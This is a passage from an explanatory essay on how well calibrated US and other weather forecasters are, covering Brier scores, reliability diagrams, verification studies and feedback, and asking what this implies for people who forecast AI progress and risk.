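# Weather forecasters' calibration and what it shows about forecasting AI

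## What weather forecasters predict and how their probabilities are judged

Weather forecasters in the United States have routinely given numerical probabilities of rain since the 1960s, and these can be checked against how often it rains. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that rain falls on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance, about 70% of the days to which she gives 70%, and so on. Weather forecasters are the usual example of a well-calibrated profession. The same test applies to anyone who states probabilities, including the people who now publish forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) and the harm it might do. Whether the record of weather forecasters has any bearing on that of AI forecasters depends a good deal on how weather forecasters work.

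### A shift at the forecast office

VTDigger's *Behind the scenes at Burlington's National Weather Service office* (2024) describes a December morning shift worked by Maureen Hastings, a lead meteorologist in Vermont. Using maps, spreadsheets and text on five computer screens, she has 52 minutes to decide whether to extend a winter weather advisory, and then she has to consider the next day's rain. This is an ordinary shift. According to the National Weather Service's official job description, *General Forecaster* (2019), forecasters spend their shifts combining all the available data to work out the current and coming weather.

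Forecasters use observations from radar, satellite pictures, ground readings and weather balloons, which staff launch twice a day at the office described in the National Weather Service's *Forecast Floor*. They also use computer models, which simulate the atmosphere forward from its present state. Meteorologists use the word "guidance" for forecasts that models or statistics produce and that the forecaster sees before deciding.

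The forecaster then edits a set of digital maps covering the next seven days, one for each element of the weather, such as temperature, wind or chance of rain. Forecasters rarely start from scratch, according to the National Weather Service's *Forecast Process*. They adjust the current maps or start from a model they prefer, and they message neighbouring offices to resolve differences at the boundaries. Software turns the finished maps into a worded forecast. In April 2025 the service and its employees' union, NWSEO (2025), agreed that offices in the contiguous states would start from the National Blend of Models, which combines the output of many models. Offices may still edit it.

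One element of a forecast is the probability of precipitation, which is the chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain, or the same amount of melted snow, falls at a given point in a stated period. The National Weather Service normally uses 12-hour periods. The American Meteorological Society's *Probability of precipitation (POP)* explains that a figure for a whole county applies to every point in it. A 30% forecast therefore does not mean that 30% of the county will get wet.

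*Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) describes an experiment at the St. Louis office in the winter of 1972–73 that illustrates forecasters' routine. The midnight shift recorded probabilities of precipitation at about 4 a.m. for "today", "tonight" and "tomorrow", and the day shift did so at about 4 p.m. for the next three periods. Forecasters chose from thirteen values: 0, 2, 5 and 10%, then every ten points up to 100%. In a little over four months, fourteen forecasters covered a total of 771 periods, and five of them covered more than 100 each.

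Forecasters soon learned the outcomes of their predictions. *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966) reprints instructions that the Weather Bureau (renamed the National Weather Service in 1970) sent to its western offices. Under those instructions, a forecast made at 4 a.m. gave a probability of precipitation for each of three 12-hour periods, the last of which ended at 5 p.m. the next day. A forecaster could therefore know all three outcomes 37 hours after making the forecast, and by then would probably have written down several more probabilities.

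### How rain probabilities reached the public

Public forecasts used to be "rain" or "no rain", with phrases such as "a slight chance of rain" for the cases in between. *Some Notes on Probability Forecasting* (Diemer, 1965), written for Weather Bureau staff, criticized this practice. If a forecaster's "rain" forecasts come true 60% of the time and his "no rain" forecasts 95% of the time, he is sorting days into two groups, one with a 60% chance of rain and one with a 5% chance. Diemer saw no reason to stop at two groups when forecasters could distinguish more. Two forecasters who agreed on the chance of snow might also word it differently, because each had his own threshold for mentioning snow. And because users have different needs, Diemer thought forecasters should not make decisions for them.

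Meteorologists long credited W. E. Cooke with the first work on stating uncertainty in weather forecasts, in 1906, but Murphy (1998) reported in *The early history of probability forecasts* that some of the reasoning was older. In the United States, regular public rain probabilities started with an insurance company. The Travelers companies of Hartford, Connecticut, founded a weather service in 1955 to broadcast on the WTIC radio and television stations, according to the Travelers Research Center's *Prospectus* (1960), and Winkler and Murphy date the first Hartford probabilities to the same year. The Weather Bureau began issuing them in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957. In the trial behind *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* (1965), the duty forecaster in Philadelphia assigned probabilities four times a day for two years.

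In June 1965 George Cressman, the Bureau's director of national meteorological services, wrote to its regional directors that he thought the most practical way to communicate uncertainty was "through the language of probability". This led to a nationwide programme, but sources disagree on the year it began. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) gives 1965, and the American Meteorological Society gives 1966. The memoranda that Diemer reprinted suggest why the dates differ. From October 1965 to March 1966 forecasters at dozens of western stations practised on daily probabilities marked "not for public release", and the regional office expected to put probabilities into most local forecasts afterwards. So forecasters there started in 1965, but much of their public probably did not see the probabilities until 1966.

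Some forecasters and members of the public resisted at first. Hazen Bedke, the Bureau's western regional director, knew of no scientific objection; the worry was that people would not understand the numbers. The programme continued despite this worry and left an archive of forecasts. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), no other field had such large sets of probability forecasts that had also been evaluated in detail.

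### Scoring a probability

Nobody can mark a single 50% forecast of rain right or wrong, because it is compatible with both rain and dry weather. Diemer told his forecasters that they would have to tabulate many 50% forecasts and their outcomes before they could say anything about them. Meteorologists use the term "verification" for this routine comparison of forecasts with observed outcomes.

Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated and still differ in what statisticians call resolution, which is how far a forecaster separates the occasions when an event is likely from the occasions when it is not. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 30% every day. Forecaster B says 10% on 60 of the days, 6 of which are wet, and 60% on the other 40, 24 of which are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B has told the wetter days from the drier ones. A has just stated the base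 rate, the long-run frequency of the event (for weather, the climatological frequency), and could have written all 100 forecasts in advance from the record books.

The most common way to express both abilities in one number is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Write the probability as a fraction, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the difference, and average the squares over all the forecasts:

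Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Diemer gives an example with forecasts of 20%, 40% and 0%, where it rains only after the second. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0, and their average, the score, is about 0.13. Brier's original formula counted the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so some papers report values twice as large. The weather service was using a slightly modified version of the formula when *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* appeared in 1988. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

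For forecaster A, each of the 30 wet days adds (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and each of the 70 dry days adds (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The total over 100 days is 21, so A's score is 0.21. For B, the 60 days at 10% add 5.4 and the 40 days at 60% add 9.6. The total is 15, so B's score is 0.15.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the score exactly into parts, which shows where B's advantage comes from:

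Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Calibration error is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the probability the forecaster gave and how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that probability. A and B both have a calibration error of zero. Resolution is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall base rate. It rained 20 points less often than the base rate after B's 10% forecasts and 30 points more often after B's 60% forecasts, so B's resolution is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.06. A used only one probability, so A's resolution is zero.

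Base-rate uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The forecaster cannot affect it. It is largest, at 0.25, for events that happen half the time, and shrinks towards zero for events that almost always or never happen. Raw Brier scores from different places or kinds of event are therefore not comparable. Someone who says 1% every day about an event that happens on one day in a hundred will score 0.0099, which looks much better than B's 0.15 but requires no forecasting skill.

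Skill corrects for this by measuring how much a forecaster's score improves on that of a simple reference forecast, usually the base rate. The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022) gives the example of a place where gusts stay below 20 knots 80% of the time. A forecaster who predicts light winds there every day will be right 80% of the time but have zero skill. Forecaster A also has zero skill, while B's skill is (0.21 − 0.15) / 0.21, or about 29%. In the western trial of 1965–66, local offices improved on climatology by an average of 21% over the first 36 hours and by 6% from 36 to 72 hours.

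A third forecaster, C, sorts the days as B does but is overconfident. C says 0% on the 60 drier days and 80% on the 40 wetter ones.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 30% on all 100 days | 10% on 60 days, 60% on 40 | 0% on 60 days, 80% on 40 |
| Wet days | 30 | 6 and 24 | 6 and 24 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
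| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.172 |
| Skill over the base rate | 0% | 29% | 18% |

C is the worst calibrated of the three and still beats A comfortably, so good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. C's fault is also easier to repair than A's. Someone who noticed that rain followed C's "80%" only 60% of the time, and C's "0%" 10% of the time, could read each 80% as 60% and each 0% as 10%. That would reproduce B's forecasts, which nobody can recover from A's.

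C's forecasts are also sharper than B's, meaning closer to 0 or 100%. Diemer treated sharpness and resolution as the same thing. The National Weather Service now distinguishes them, because anyone can make forecasts sharper by exaggerating. B and C, for example, have equal resolution.

### Reading a reliability diagram

Meteorologists often call calibration "reliability" and check it with a reliability diagram. The horizontal axis shows the probabilities the forecaster stated, and the vertical axis shows how often the event then happened. Each probability the forecaster used gets one dot. Perfect calibration puts every dot on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. A dot below the diagonal means the event happened less often than the forecaster said, which meteorologists call over-forecasting, and a dot above it means under-forecasting.

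Forecaster A's diagram has a single dot, on the diagonal at 30%. B's has two, also on the diagonal, at 10% and 60%. The vertical distance between B's dots roughly shows B's resolution. C's dots are at the same heights as B's but further apart sideways, one above the diagonal and one below it, so a line through them is flatter than the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence.

Real diagrams are messier and have more dots. Diemer reproduced one for the Weather Bureau's Salt Lake City forecasters, covering October 1960 to September 1964. The forecasts from 0 to 20% lay closest to the diagonal, and the forecasters over-forecast rain more as their stated probabilities rose. Another diagram in the same note, for San Francisco, has the axes swapped, so a dot *above* the line means over-forecasting.

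The number of forecasts behind each dot matters as much as its position, and careful authors print it alongside. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 30% on ten occasions, there is about a one in eight chance that it will rain on exactly one of them, which would put the dot at 10% and make the forecaster look badly calibrated. After a thousand such forecasts, the dot will usually lie within three percentage points of 30% if the occasions are independent. A weather office can collect a thousand forecasts fairly quickly.

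### The forecasters of AI

People who publish dated or probabilistic forecasts of AI are a looser group than weather forecasters, with no shifts and no standard form of forecast. Some are researchers who answer surveys, such as those the AI Impacts project sends to people who publish at machine-learning conferences. Some sit on panels, such as those of the Forecasting Research Institute, which recruits both subject specialists and people with strong records on other kinds of question. Others enter their probabilities on public platforms such as Metaculus, or build timeline models, which extend measured trends to a date. Many of their questions are about capability levels, such as whether any system will reach a given score on a given test by the end of a given year. They also forecast arrival dates, such as the year in which machines will do every task better than people, and the probability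 of a catastrophe, up to human extinction. In principle, the Brier score and the reliability diagram work for all of these. But weather forecasters built their record under these conditions: quick feedback, situations that kept repeating, a definition of rain fixed in advance, honest scoring, and computer guidance. Which of those conditions produced the record, and which of them hold for people who forecast AI?

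## How well calibrated weather forecasters are

American weather forecasters' rain probabilities are close to the observed frequencies, though a large enough sample shows errors of several percentage points. Their calibration also depends on what they forecast and how they have to state it. Much of the early evidence comes from Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), they drew on routine rain forecasts and experiments with temperature, and concluded that forecasters could state both kinds of probability "in a reliable manner". By 1984, when *Probability forecasting in meteorology* was published, the Weather Service was also using statistical methods alone to produce probabilities for many kinds of weather, as an alternative to forecasters' own.

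### Two years of rain forecasts

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) ran a much larger test in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*. At 6 p.m. Eastern time every day from November 2008 to October 2010, they collected probability of precipitation (PoP) forecasts from the public websites of the National Weather Service (NWS) and two companies, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather. They compared almost 13 million forecasts with readings at 734 weather stations across the contiguous United States. Of these forecasts, 1.4 million came from the Weather Service and covered 12-hour periods starting 13, 37 and 61 hours after collection.

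| Weather Service forecasts | Average forecast | How often rain or snow fell | Brier score | Skill over the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–March, 1 day ahead | 20.1% | 21.8% | 0.090 | 46.9% |
| October–March, 2 days | 18.8% | 21.9% | 0.101 | 40.9% |
| October–March, 3 days | 16.8% | 21.8% | 0.114 | 32.9% |
| April–September, 1 day | 18.9% | 22.0% | 0.110 | 35.8% |
| April–September, 2 days | 17.5% | 21.9% | 0.121 | 29.5% |
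| April–September, 3 days | 15.8% | 21.9% | 0.133 | 22.3% |

The average forecast was too low in every row, and the gap grew with lead time. The website's design probably explains part of this. The Weather Service did not display a 0% chance and seldom displayed 10%, so Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as 0%, as they thought most readers would. Forecasters had probably given a 10% chance for some of those blanks, so counting them as 0% would lower the average, although the published figures don't show by how much.

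The averages could also hide errors that cancel out, so it is better to look at each stated probability separately. For the warm season, the researchers drew a reliability diagram with a band around the diagonal that would contain a perfectly calibrated forecaster's dot 99% of the time. Most of the Weather Service's dots were outside the band. One day ahead, only the 10% and 90% forecasts were inside it, and the 20% and 30% forecasts were very close to it. When forecasters gave a probability from 40% to 80%, rain fell about five percentage points more often than they had forecast.

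This test is very strict. If forecasters said 50% on 10,000 occasions, the band would reach only 1.3 points on either side of 50%. The band is also too narrow because it assumes that every forecast is independent of the others. Bickel and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, since one storm can wet dozens of stations. The error also has little effect on accuracy scores. A five-point gap adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the Brier score of the forecasts concerned, compared with a score of 0.110 for all one-day forecasts that season.

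Rounding may have caused much of the error. The researchers suggest reading "40%" as anywhere between 40% and 50%, so a user would do better to treat it as 45%.

In the warm-season diagram, the forecasters' lowest probabilities were about right and their high ones were slightly too low. If they had simply been too timid, their low probabilities would also have been slightly too high. Diemer's Salt Lake City forecasters had the opposite error in the early 1960s, when their high probabilities were slightly too high. The errors are small in both cases, but their direction does not seem to have stayed the same over the decades.

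Another check for overconfidence also covers the cold months. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, skill equals the variance of the forecasts (how widely they spread around their average) divided by the variance of the outcomes. Forecaster B from the earlier example passes this test, since 0.06 / 0.21 = 29%, which is B's skill. Overconfident forecaster C fails it, with a ratio of 73% but a skill of only 18%.

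For the Weather Service's one-day forecasts, the same calculation gives 36% in the warm season, matching actual skill, and 55% in the cool season, when actual skill was 47%. The cool-season forecasts were therefore somewhat overconfident, at least as they appeared on the website. The blanks may partly explain this too, because they turned some 10% forecasts into 0%. When the Weather Service did show 10%, it was mostly for isolated showers of the kind typical of summer.

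### How much the rain forecasts say

Calibration made little difference to the scores in Bickel and colleagues' data. Resolution was roughly ten times as large as calibration error, so it accounted for nearly all of the Weather Service's skill and for most of the differences between places. For forecasts made one day ahead in the cool season, skill ranged from 28% on the northern plains to 52% in the Southeast.

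As lead time increased from one day to three, resolution fell steadily while calibration stayed nearly the same. The researchers expected this, since a forecaster who knows less can move their forecasts closer to the base rate and remain calibrated.

Summer rain was hard to predict even one day ahead. When it did rain, the previous day's forecast was almost equally likely to have been any value from 20% to 60%, and it was very rarely 90% or more. Forecasters were better at identifying dry periods.

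The two companies' forecasts show that poorly calibrated forecasts can still be useful. When The Weather Channel forecast a 70% chance of rain one day ahead, it rained 84% of the time, more often than when it forecast 80%. The researchers remark that someone planning a picnic might not care about the difference, but an electricity company might. The Weather Channel's one-day forecasts still had a skill of 42% in the cool season and 33% in the warm season, only a few points below the Weather Service's.

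Its forecasts for eight and nine days ahead had negative skill, meaning a user would have done better by always predicting the base rate. The company also had a policy of not forecasting 50%. Its most common eight-day forecast was a 60% chance of rain, but rain fell in about 22% of the periods in the sample.

CustomWeather's long-range forecasts show even more clearly why forecasts shouldn't be judged by their averages. Its ten-day forecasts for the cool season gave an average chance of precipitation of 30.1%, and rain or snow fell on 30.7% of days. (CustomWeather forecast for 24-hour periods, so its base rate was higher.) But their skill was minus 20%. They were nearly useless on any particular day because rain followed high and low forecasts about equally often. Anyone with the researchers' tables could have recalibrated such forecasts to make their skill positive, but the recalibrated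 forecasts would have stayed close to the base rate.

By contrast, CustomWeather's one-day warm-season forecasts were the most biased in the dataset. They averaged 26.0%, while the true frequency was 32.4%, and their skill was +31%.

The researchers concluded that in most cases The Weather Channel added no skill to the government's forecasts. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the Weather Service's 12-hour period began earlier in the western states, so The Weather Channel had to forecast up to three hours further ahead there. But in the Northeast, where both forecast the same hours, the Weather Service still had higher one-day skill in the cool season, 50% to The Weather Channel's 44%.

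A much smaller 1992 study by Murphy and Winkler found a one-day skill of 57% for the Weather Service in the cool season, compared with 47% for the later forecasts. The later forecasts were about three points better at both two and three days. The samples are so different that it is hard to infer a trend. The 2008–10 forecasts also predate the 2025 agreement to start every forecast from the National Blend of Models, so the forecasters who made them had somewhat more freedom than today's.

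### Temperature intervals

Forecasters can express their uncertainty about whether it will rain with one number, but uncertainty about temperature is harder to express. In the 1970s, public forecasts gave a single temperature or sometimes a range with no probability attached. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, point out that "between 70° and 76°" could mean near certainty in stable weather and only an even chance in changeable weather. They wanted to know whether forecasters could give credible intervals, which are ranges with a probability attached.

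Four forecasters in Denver tried this between August 1972 and March 1973. They had 18 to 31 years of forecasting experience and had been stating probabilities for four to eight years. Five forecasters in Milwaukee, on average less experienced, did the same between October 1974 and July 1975. All of them worked from written instructions during ordinary shifts, with no help from the researchers once they had started.

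*The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1975) reports both experiments. Five of the nine forecasters made 50% and 75% intervals for the day's high and low. They began with the median, the temperature they thought the outcome was equally likely to be above or below. They then split the range on each side of the median into two equally likely parts, and split each outer part the same way. A forecaster whose five values were 54, 57, 60, 63 and 66°F would have a 50% interval of 57 to 63 and a 75% interval of 54 to 66.

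| Forecasters who chose the width | Denver | Milwaukee |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 132 | 432 |
| Temperatures inside the 50% intervals | 45.5% | 53.9% |
| Temperatures inside the 75% intervals | 73.5% | 79.4% |
| Average width of the 50% intervals | 6.2°F | 5.9°F |
| Width of 50% intervals from past records | 14.8°F | 14.5°F |

These results are very good. With 132 forecasts, the share of outcomes falling inside a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 50% intervals would often differ from 50% by four or five percentage points through luck alone. The Milwaukee 75% intervals may have been slightly too wide.

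The last two rows matter just as much, because anyone can make calibrated intervals from old temperature records. Murphy and Winkler built intervals from the previous five years of temperatures. At the 50% level, these contained 44.7% of Denver temperatures, about as close to 50% as the forecasters came, but they were more than twice as wide as the forecasters' intervals.

The totals hide some unevenness. In Denver, the 50% intervals contained 51.5% of temperatures for forecasts made 12 hours ahead but only 39.4% for those made 24 hours ahead, although each figure comes from just 66 forecasts. The forecasters there widened their intervals by an average of 0.3°F for the longer lead time, which was probably too little.

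The other four forecasters had a slightly different task. After choosing a median, they had to give the probability that the temperature would fall within a 5°F interval centred on it, and then within a 9°F interval. These probabilities were too high:

| Forecasters given the width | Average probability stated | Temperatures inside |
|---|---|---|
| Denver, 5°F intervals | 60% | 46% |
| Denver, 9°F intervals | 80% | 66% |
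| Milwaukee, 5°F intervals | 47% | 40% |
| Milwaukee, 9°F intervals | 72% | 66% |

The Denver forecasters were overconfident by 14 percentage points at both interval widths, a much larger error than the Weather Service made with rain. The probabilities Murphy and Winkler computed from past records were better calibrated than the forecasters' at both offices, but far less informative. For a 5°F interval, they were about 23%, compared with the Denver forecasters' 60%.

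The form of the question may have caused the overconfidence, since people may find it easier to judge two ranges as equally likely than to put a number on a given range. But the difference might just reflect who the forecasters were, because different people did the two tasks and only two at each office used fixed-width ranges. Either way, the experiments show that experienced forecasters can be clearly miscalibrated even when predicting a familiar quantity at a familiar place.

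Murphy and Winkler's temperature experiments give little support to the idea that forecasters need long experience to do well. The forecaster who seemed to do best, in Milwaukee, had only a year and a half of experience. His 50% intervals were the narrowest, at 4.8°F, and contained 53% of the observed temperatures. When Murphy and Winkler compared the first half of each person's forecasts with the second half, they found no sign of learning. But nine people over a few months is a small sample, and all of them had already spent more than a year stating probabilities of rain. They could not have copied their intervals from computer guidance, because it gave them only a single figure for temperature.

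### Are they among the best-calibrated professionals?

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982) reviewed the research up to 1980 in *Calibration of probabilities*. The first generalization in the summary of the 1981 version, reprinted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), is that weather forecasters, who typically have several years of experience in assessing probabilities, are "quite well calibrated". Murphy and Winkler had earlier been struck that similar experiments on other subjects did not produce such reliable intervals. They suspected it helped that their participants were experienced and doing their real job, whereas other researchers had mostly tested novices in a laboratory.

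Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, describe meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as well calibrated in their own domains. They also cite studies in which parole officers, judges and investment managers predicted poorly.

For *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987), Gideon Keren asked tournament players, after the bidding and before the play, how likely it was that the final contract would be made. The experts' probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident. The experts' calibration rivals that of weather forecasters, although Keren's sample was tiny compared with the Weather Service's archive. A bridge deal also lasts only a few minutes, and the player can see some of the cards.

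Writers on calibration usually contrast weather forecasters with physicians. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981), by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead, compared physicians' estimates of the probability that patients with a cough had pneumonia with the results of chest X-rays. The estimates were far too high. Even among patients the physicians thought very likely to have pneumonia, only a small minority did.

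This looks damning, but there are several reasons to doubt that the physicians were simply worse judges.

One difference between weather forecasting and medical diagnosis is the base rate. Most coughs are not pneumonia, so a physician alert to a rare disease has a lot of room to overestimate its probability and very little to underestimate it. Rain fell in more than a fifth of the periods the Weather Service forecast, which leaves room for errors in both directions.

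Physicians' estimates can be useful even when they are poorly calibrated. Like forecaster C, a physician who overstates the risk for the patients who look sickest can still have more skill than one who gives every patient the base rate.

Another reason is that physicians do not normally write down probabilities. They decide whether to order an X-ray or prescribe a drug, and they gave probabilities only because the researchers asked for them. Weather forecasters write probabilities on every shift. Bridge players fit this explanation less well because they don't announce percentages either, but they constantly work out odds, and their bids amount to bets on those odds.

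The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. Missing a case of pneumonia can kill the patient, while an unnecessary X-ray wastes a little money and time. A physician who says "80%" may therefore partly mean "we had better check". The Brier score penalizes this caution because it treats errors in both directions alike. Weather forecasters feel similar pressures when they have an audience to please, and some commercial forecasters have overstated the chance of rain. If a physician's estimate mixes belief with caution, its poor calibration tells us little about what the physician believed.

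Political experts are harder to excuse than physicians because they did badly on skill as well as calibration. The physicians' poor calibration does not by itself show a lack of skill. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over many years from people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They stated extreme probabilities too readily and had trouble beating crude rules, such as predicting that things would stay as they were.

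This is partly because Tetlock's experts faced harder questions. They often had to forecast years ahead, in situations without close precedent, whereas rain forecasters look a day or two ahead and get many easy dry days. An expert who faced only hard questions could still have been calibrated by staying close to the base rates, as the Weather Service's forecasters did when their lead time grew. But that is hard to do without tabulated base rates, which rain forecasters have.

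The best remedy is to give different people the same questions. The research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored a series of tournaments that did this for political forecasts. Mellers and colleagues describe how thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Each year the organizers labelled the best 2% "superforecasters" and put them into teams. The superforecasters then became more accurate, whereas their accuracy would have fallen if they had only been lucky. Their Brier scores were roughly 30% better than those of US intelligence analysts on the same questions. Because both groups answered the same questions, difficulty cannot explain the gap, so at least some of the experts' trouble lies with the forecasters and the way they work.

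Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test of weather forecasters and physicians, and a fair one is hard to imagine. When predicting rain a day or two ahead, weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals, along with expert bridge players. The evidence for ranking them above other professions is weaker, because people in those professions mostly had to predict rarer events, predict further ahead, or give numbers they had never had to give before. The Denver forecasters who had to put probabilities on fixed temperature ranges were in a similar position to those physicians, and they were overconfident too.

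## Whether feedback produced the calibration

Rain forecasters find out whether they were right within a day or two, and expert bridge players within minutes. Writers on calibration often treat this quick feedback as the reason both groups are well calibrated. *Stay calibrated* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2025) compares calibration to physical fitness, which people build through habit, feedback and repetition, and gives weather forecasters as one of its examples.

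Forecasters may be well calibrated for reasons other than quick feedback, such as computer guidance, fixed definitions or weather that keeps repeating. In the 1976 version of their review, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips wrote that one might assume daily experience with probabilities explained forecasters' excellence, but they wanted research on how much training people need and what kind of feedback works best. They could not tell whether forecasters did well on temperature intervals because of training, experience, special instructions or something about temperature itself.

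It seems doubtful that people become calibrated simply by finding out what happened. The Weather Channel's forecasters could see the next day's rain as easily as the Weather Service's could, but they were worse calibrated, although company policy may explain some of that. The Denver forecasters had found out the temperature every day on the job for 18 years or more, and two of them were still overconfident about it.

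### Outcomes and scores

Outcome feedback is information about what happened, for example that it rained. Performance feedback is information about the forecaster's own record, such as a Brier score or a reliability diagram of their last 500 forecasts. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) adds environmental feedback, meaning facts about the thing to be predicted. An example is telling a doctor that a high fever is associated with pneumonia.

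Outcomes are a poor guide to calibration unless someone compiles them. Suppose a forecaster says 70% when she should say 60%. After 100 such forecasts, the observed frequency will usually be within about five points of the true one, so the error will start to show. But if she writes 600 probabilities a year and one in twenty is 70%, she will need more than three years to make 100 such forecasts, and she will need a record of them all. She could find the error much sooner by looking at all her high probabilities together, or at her whole office's forecasts, though someone would have to compile those too.

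Outcomes are also noisy. *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022) reviews several decades of experiments in which outcome feedback often did little. It repeats a common explanation, that forecasters cannot tell how much of their latest error came from faulty judgment and how much from chance.

### Two years of forecasts in the Netherlands

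If feedback produced the calibration, forecasters who already see the weather every day should still improve when shown their scores. *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy and Daan, 1984) compares the first and second years of the Zierikzee experiment in the Netherlands. The forecasters saw the results of their first-year forecasts before making the later ones. In 1985 Murphy and three colleagues published a further study, of probability forecasts for different amounts of rain. Onkal and Muradoglu (1995), in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, cite both as field studies in which calibration feedback worked for weather forecasters.

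Murphy and Daan were right to put both "feedback" and "experience" in their title. By the second year, each forecaster had seen some scores and had a year's practice, and either could have produced an improvement. The weather may also have differed between the years, which can change a Brier score even if the forecasters' skill stays the same. Separating these causes would take a second group who practised for just as long, on the same days, without seeing any scores.

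Still, the result is evidence that seeing outcomes doesn't fully explain the forecasters' calibration. As professionals, they found out what the weather had done whether or not anybody scored them. If their calibration improved over the two years, then seeing daily outcomes had not already taught them all they could learn about being calibrated.

### What Australian forecasters learned from their scores

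More detailed evidence comes from Australia, where the Bureau of Meteorology keeps both the automated forecast and the version its forecasters issue after editing it. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that compares the two. Jive began as a research project in 2015 and entered the Bureau's regular operations in 2022. It matches forecasts with readings from weather stations, which the developers chose over interpolated maps partly because forecasters said they would trust the results more.

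The computer's figures and the forecasters' edited versions are for the same place and day, so both are checked against the same weather. This avoids one of the problems with the Dutch experiment.

In the 2016 dry season (May to September), forecasters in the Northern Territory made automated temperature forecasts worse by adjusting them. They did not know this because they had no access to verification results at the time. They did have outcome feedback, since they could look up the previous day's temperature. But if a forecaster raises an automated forecast from 33°C to 34°C and the actual temperature is 32°C, she learns only that she was two degrees out. To learn that her edit doubled the error, she has to compare the automated forecast with the outcome, and she has to do this for many days to learn whether that result is typical.

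Once the forecasters and their managers saw the results, they mostly left the automated temperatures alone. In the following seasons, the official forecasts gained more than a day of skill at short lead times, so two-day forecasts were better than one-day forecasts had been. The computer models have historically gained about one day of skill per decade.

Sieck and Arkes (2005) saw something similar in a laboratory. Their participants used five cues to judge whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide, and they could consult a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time. They seldom looked at it, were less accurate than it was, and were highly overconfident. Neither outcome feedback nor ordinary calibration feedback reduced their overconfidence, but an enhanced form of calibration feedback did, and participants then relied more on the equation and made better judgments.

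After Australian forecasters had mostly stopped editing the computer's everyday temperature forecasts, many still adjusted its forecasts of extreme heat because they believed they could improve them. Ordinary averages could not show whether they were right, because very hot days are a small part of any season. The Bureau's scientists therefore developed a score that gives weight only to the top few per cent of temperatures at each station. By that score, the edits did improve the forecasts, adding about a day of skill for extreme maximum temperatures at the shorter lead times during the Black Summer of 2019–20. The ordinary score showed no such gain, so forecasters who were given only that score might well have concluded that they should stop editing.

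Forecasters also found biases in the guidance and corrected them:

- In south-western Western Australia, the automated wind forecasts were too low. The cause was a set of privately run weather stations whose instruments stood at non-standard heights, which had contaminated the data used to calibrate the forecasts. Forecasters applied corrections based on the verification results, and in the winter of 2023 the official wind forecasts were one to two days of skill better than the automated ones at short lead times.
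- The automated probabilities of rain were also too low. Forecasters used past forecasts and outcomes to work out, area by area, how to convert each automated probability into a better one, and then applied the conversion routinely. This gained them between half a day and a day of skill, measured by the Brier score.

Of these cases, only the rain probabilities directly concern calibration, since the others are about errors in a single predicted number. The forecasters corrected the rain probabilities by fitting a rule to past data, which changed the probabilities but kept the forecasts in the same order. The same kind of correction would have turned forecaster C's probabilities into forecaster B's. It is unclear whether correcting the rain forecasts changed anyone's own sense of what 40% means.

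Loveday and colleagues all worked for the Bureau and chose their examples to show how useful verification is, so failures may be missing. They also had no comparison group of forecasters who didn't see the verification results. The lack of a comparison group hardly matters for the Northern Territory, because dropping edits that make a forecast worse will improve it, whatever else the forecasters have learned. In the other cases, too, the researchers could compare the edited forecast with the unedited one.

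The forecasters' daily routine suggests how they turn outcomes into more useful feedback. On one screen they can see how their own forecasts, the automated forecasts and the computer models performed at each station over recent days. When they find an error, they often recalculate the results over many dates to see whether it is systematic before they change how they forecast. This guards against the problem of noise that Niu and Harvey describe.

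### Laboratory experiments

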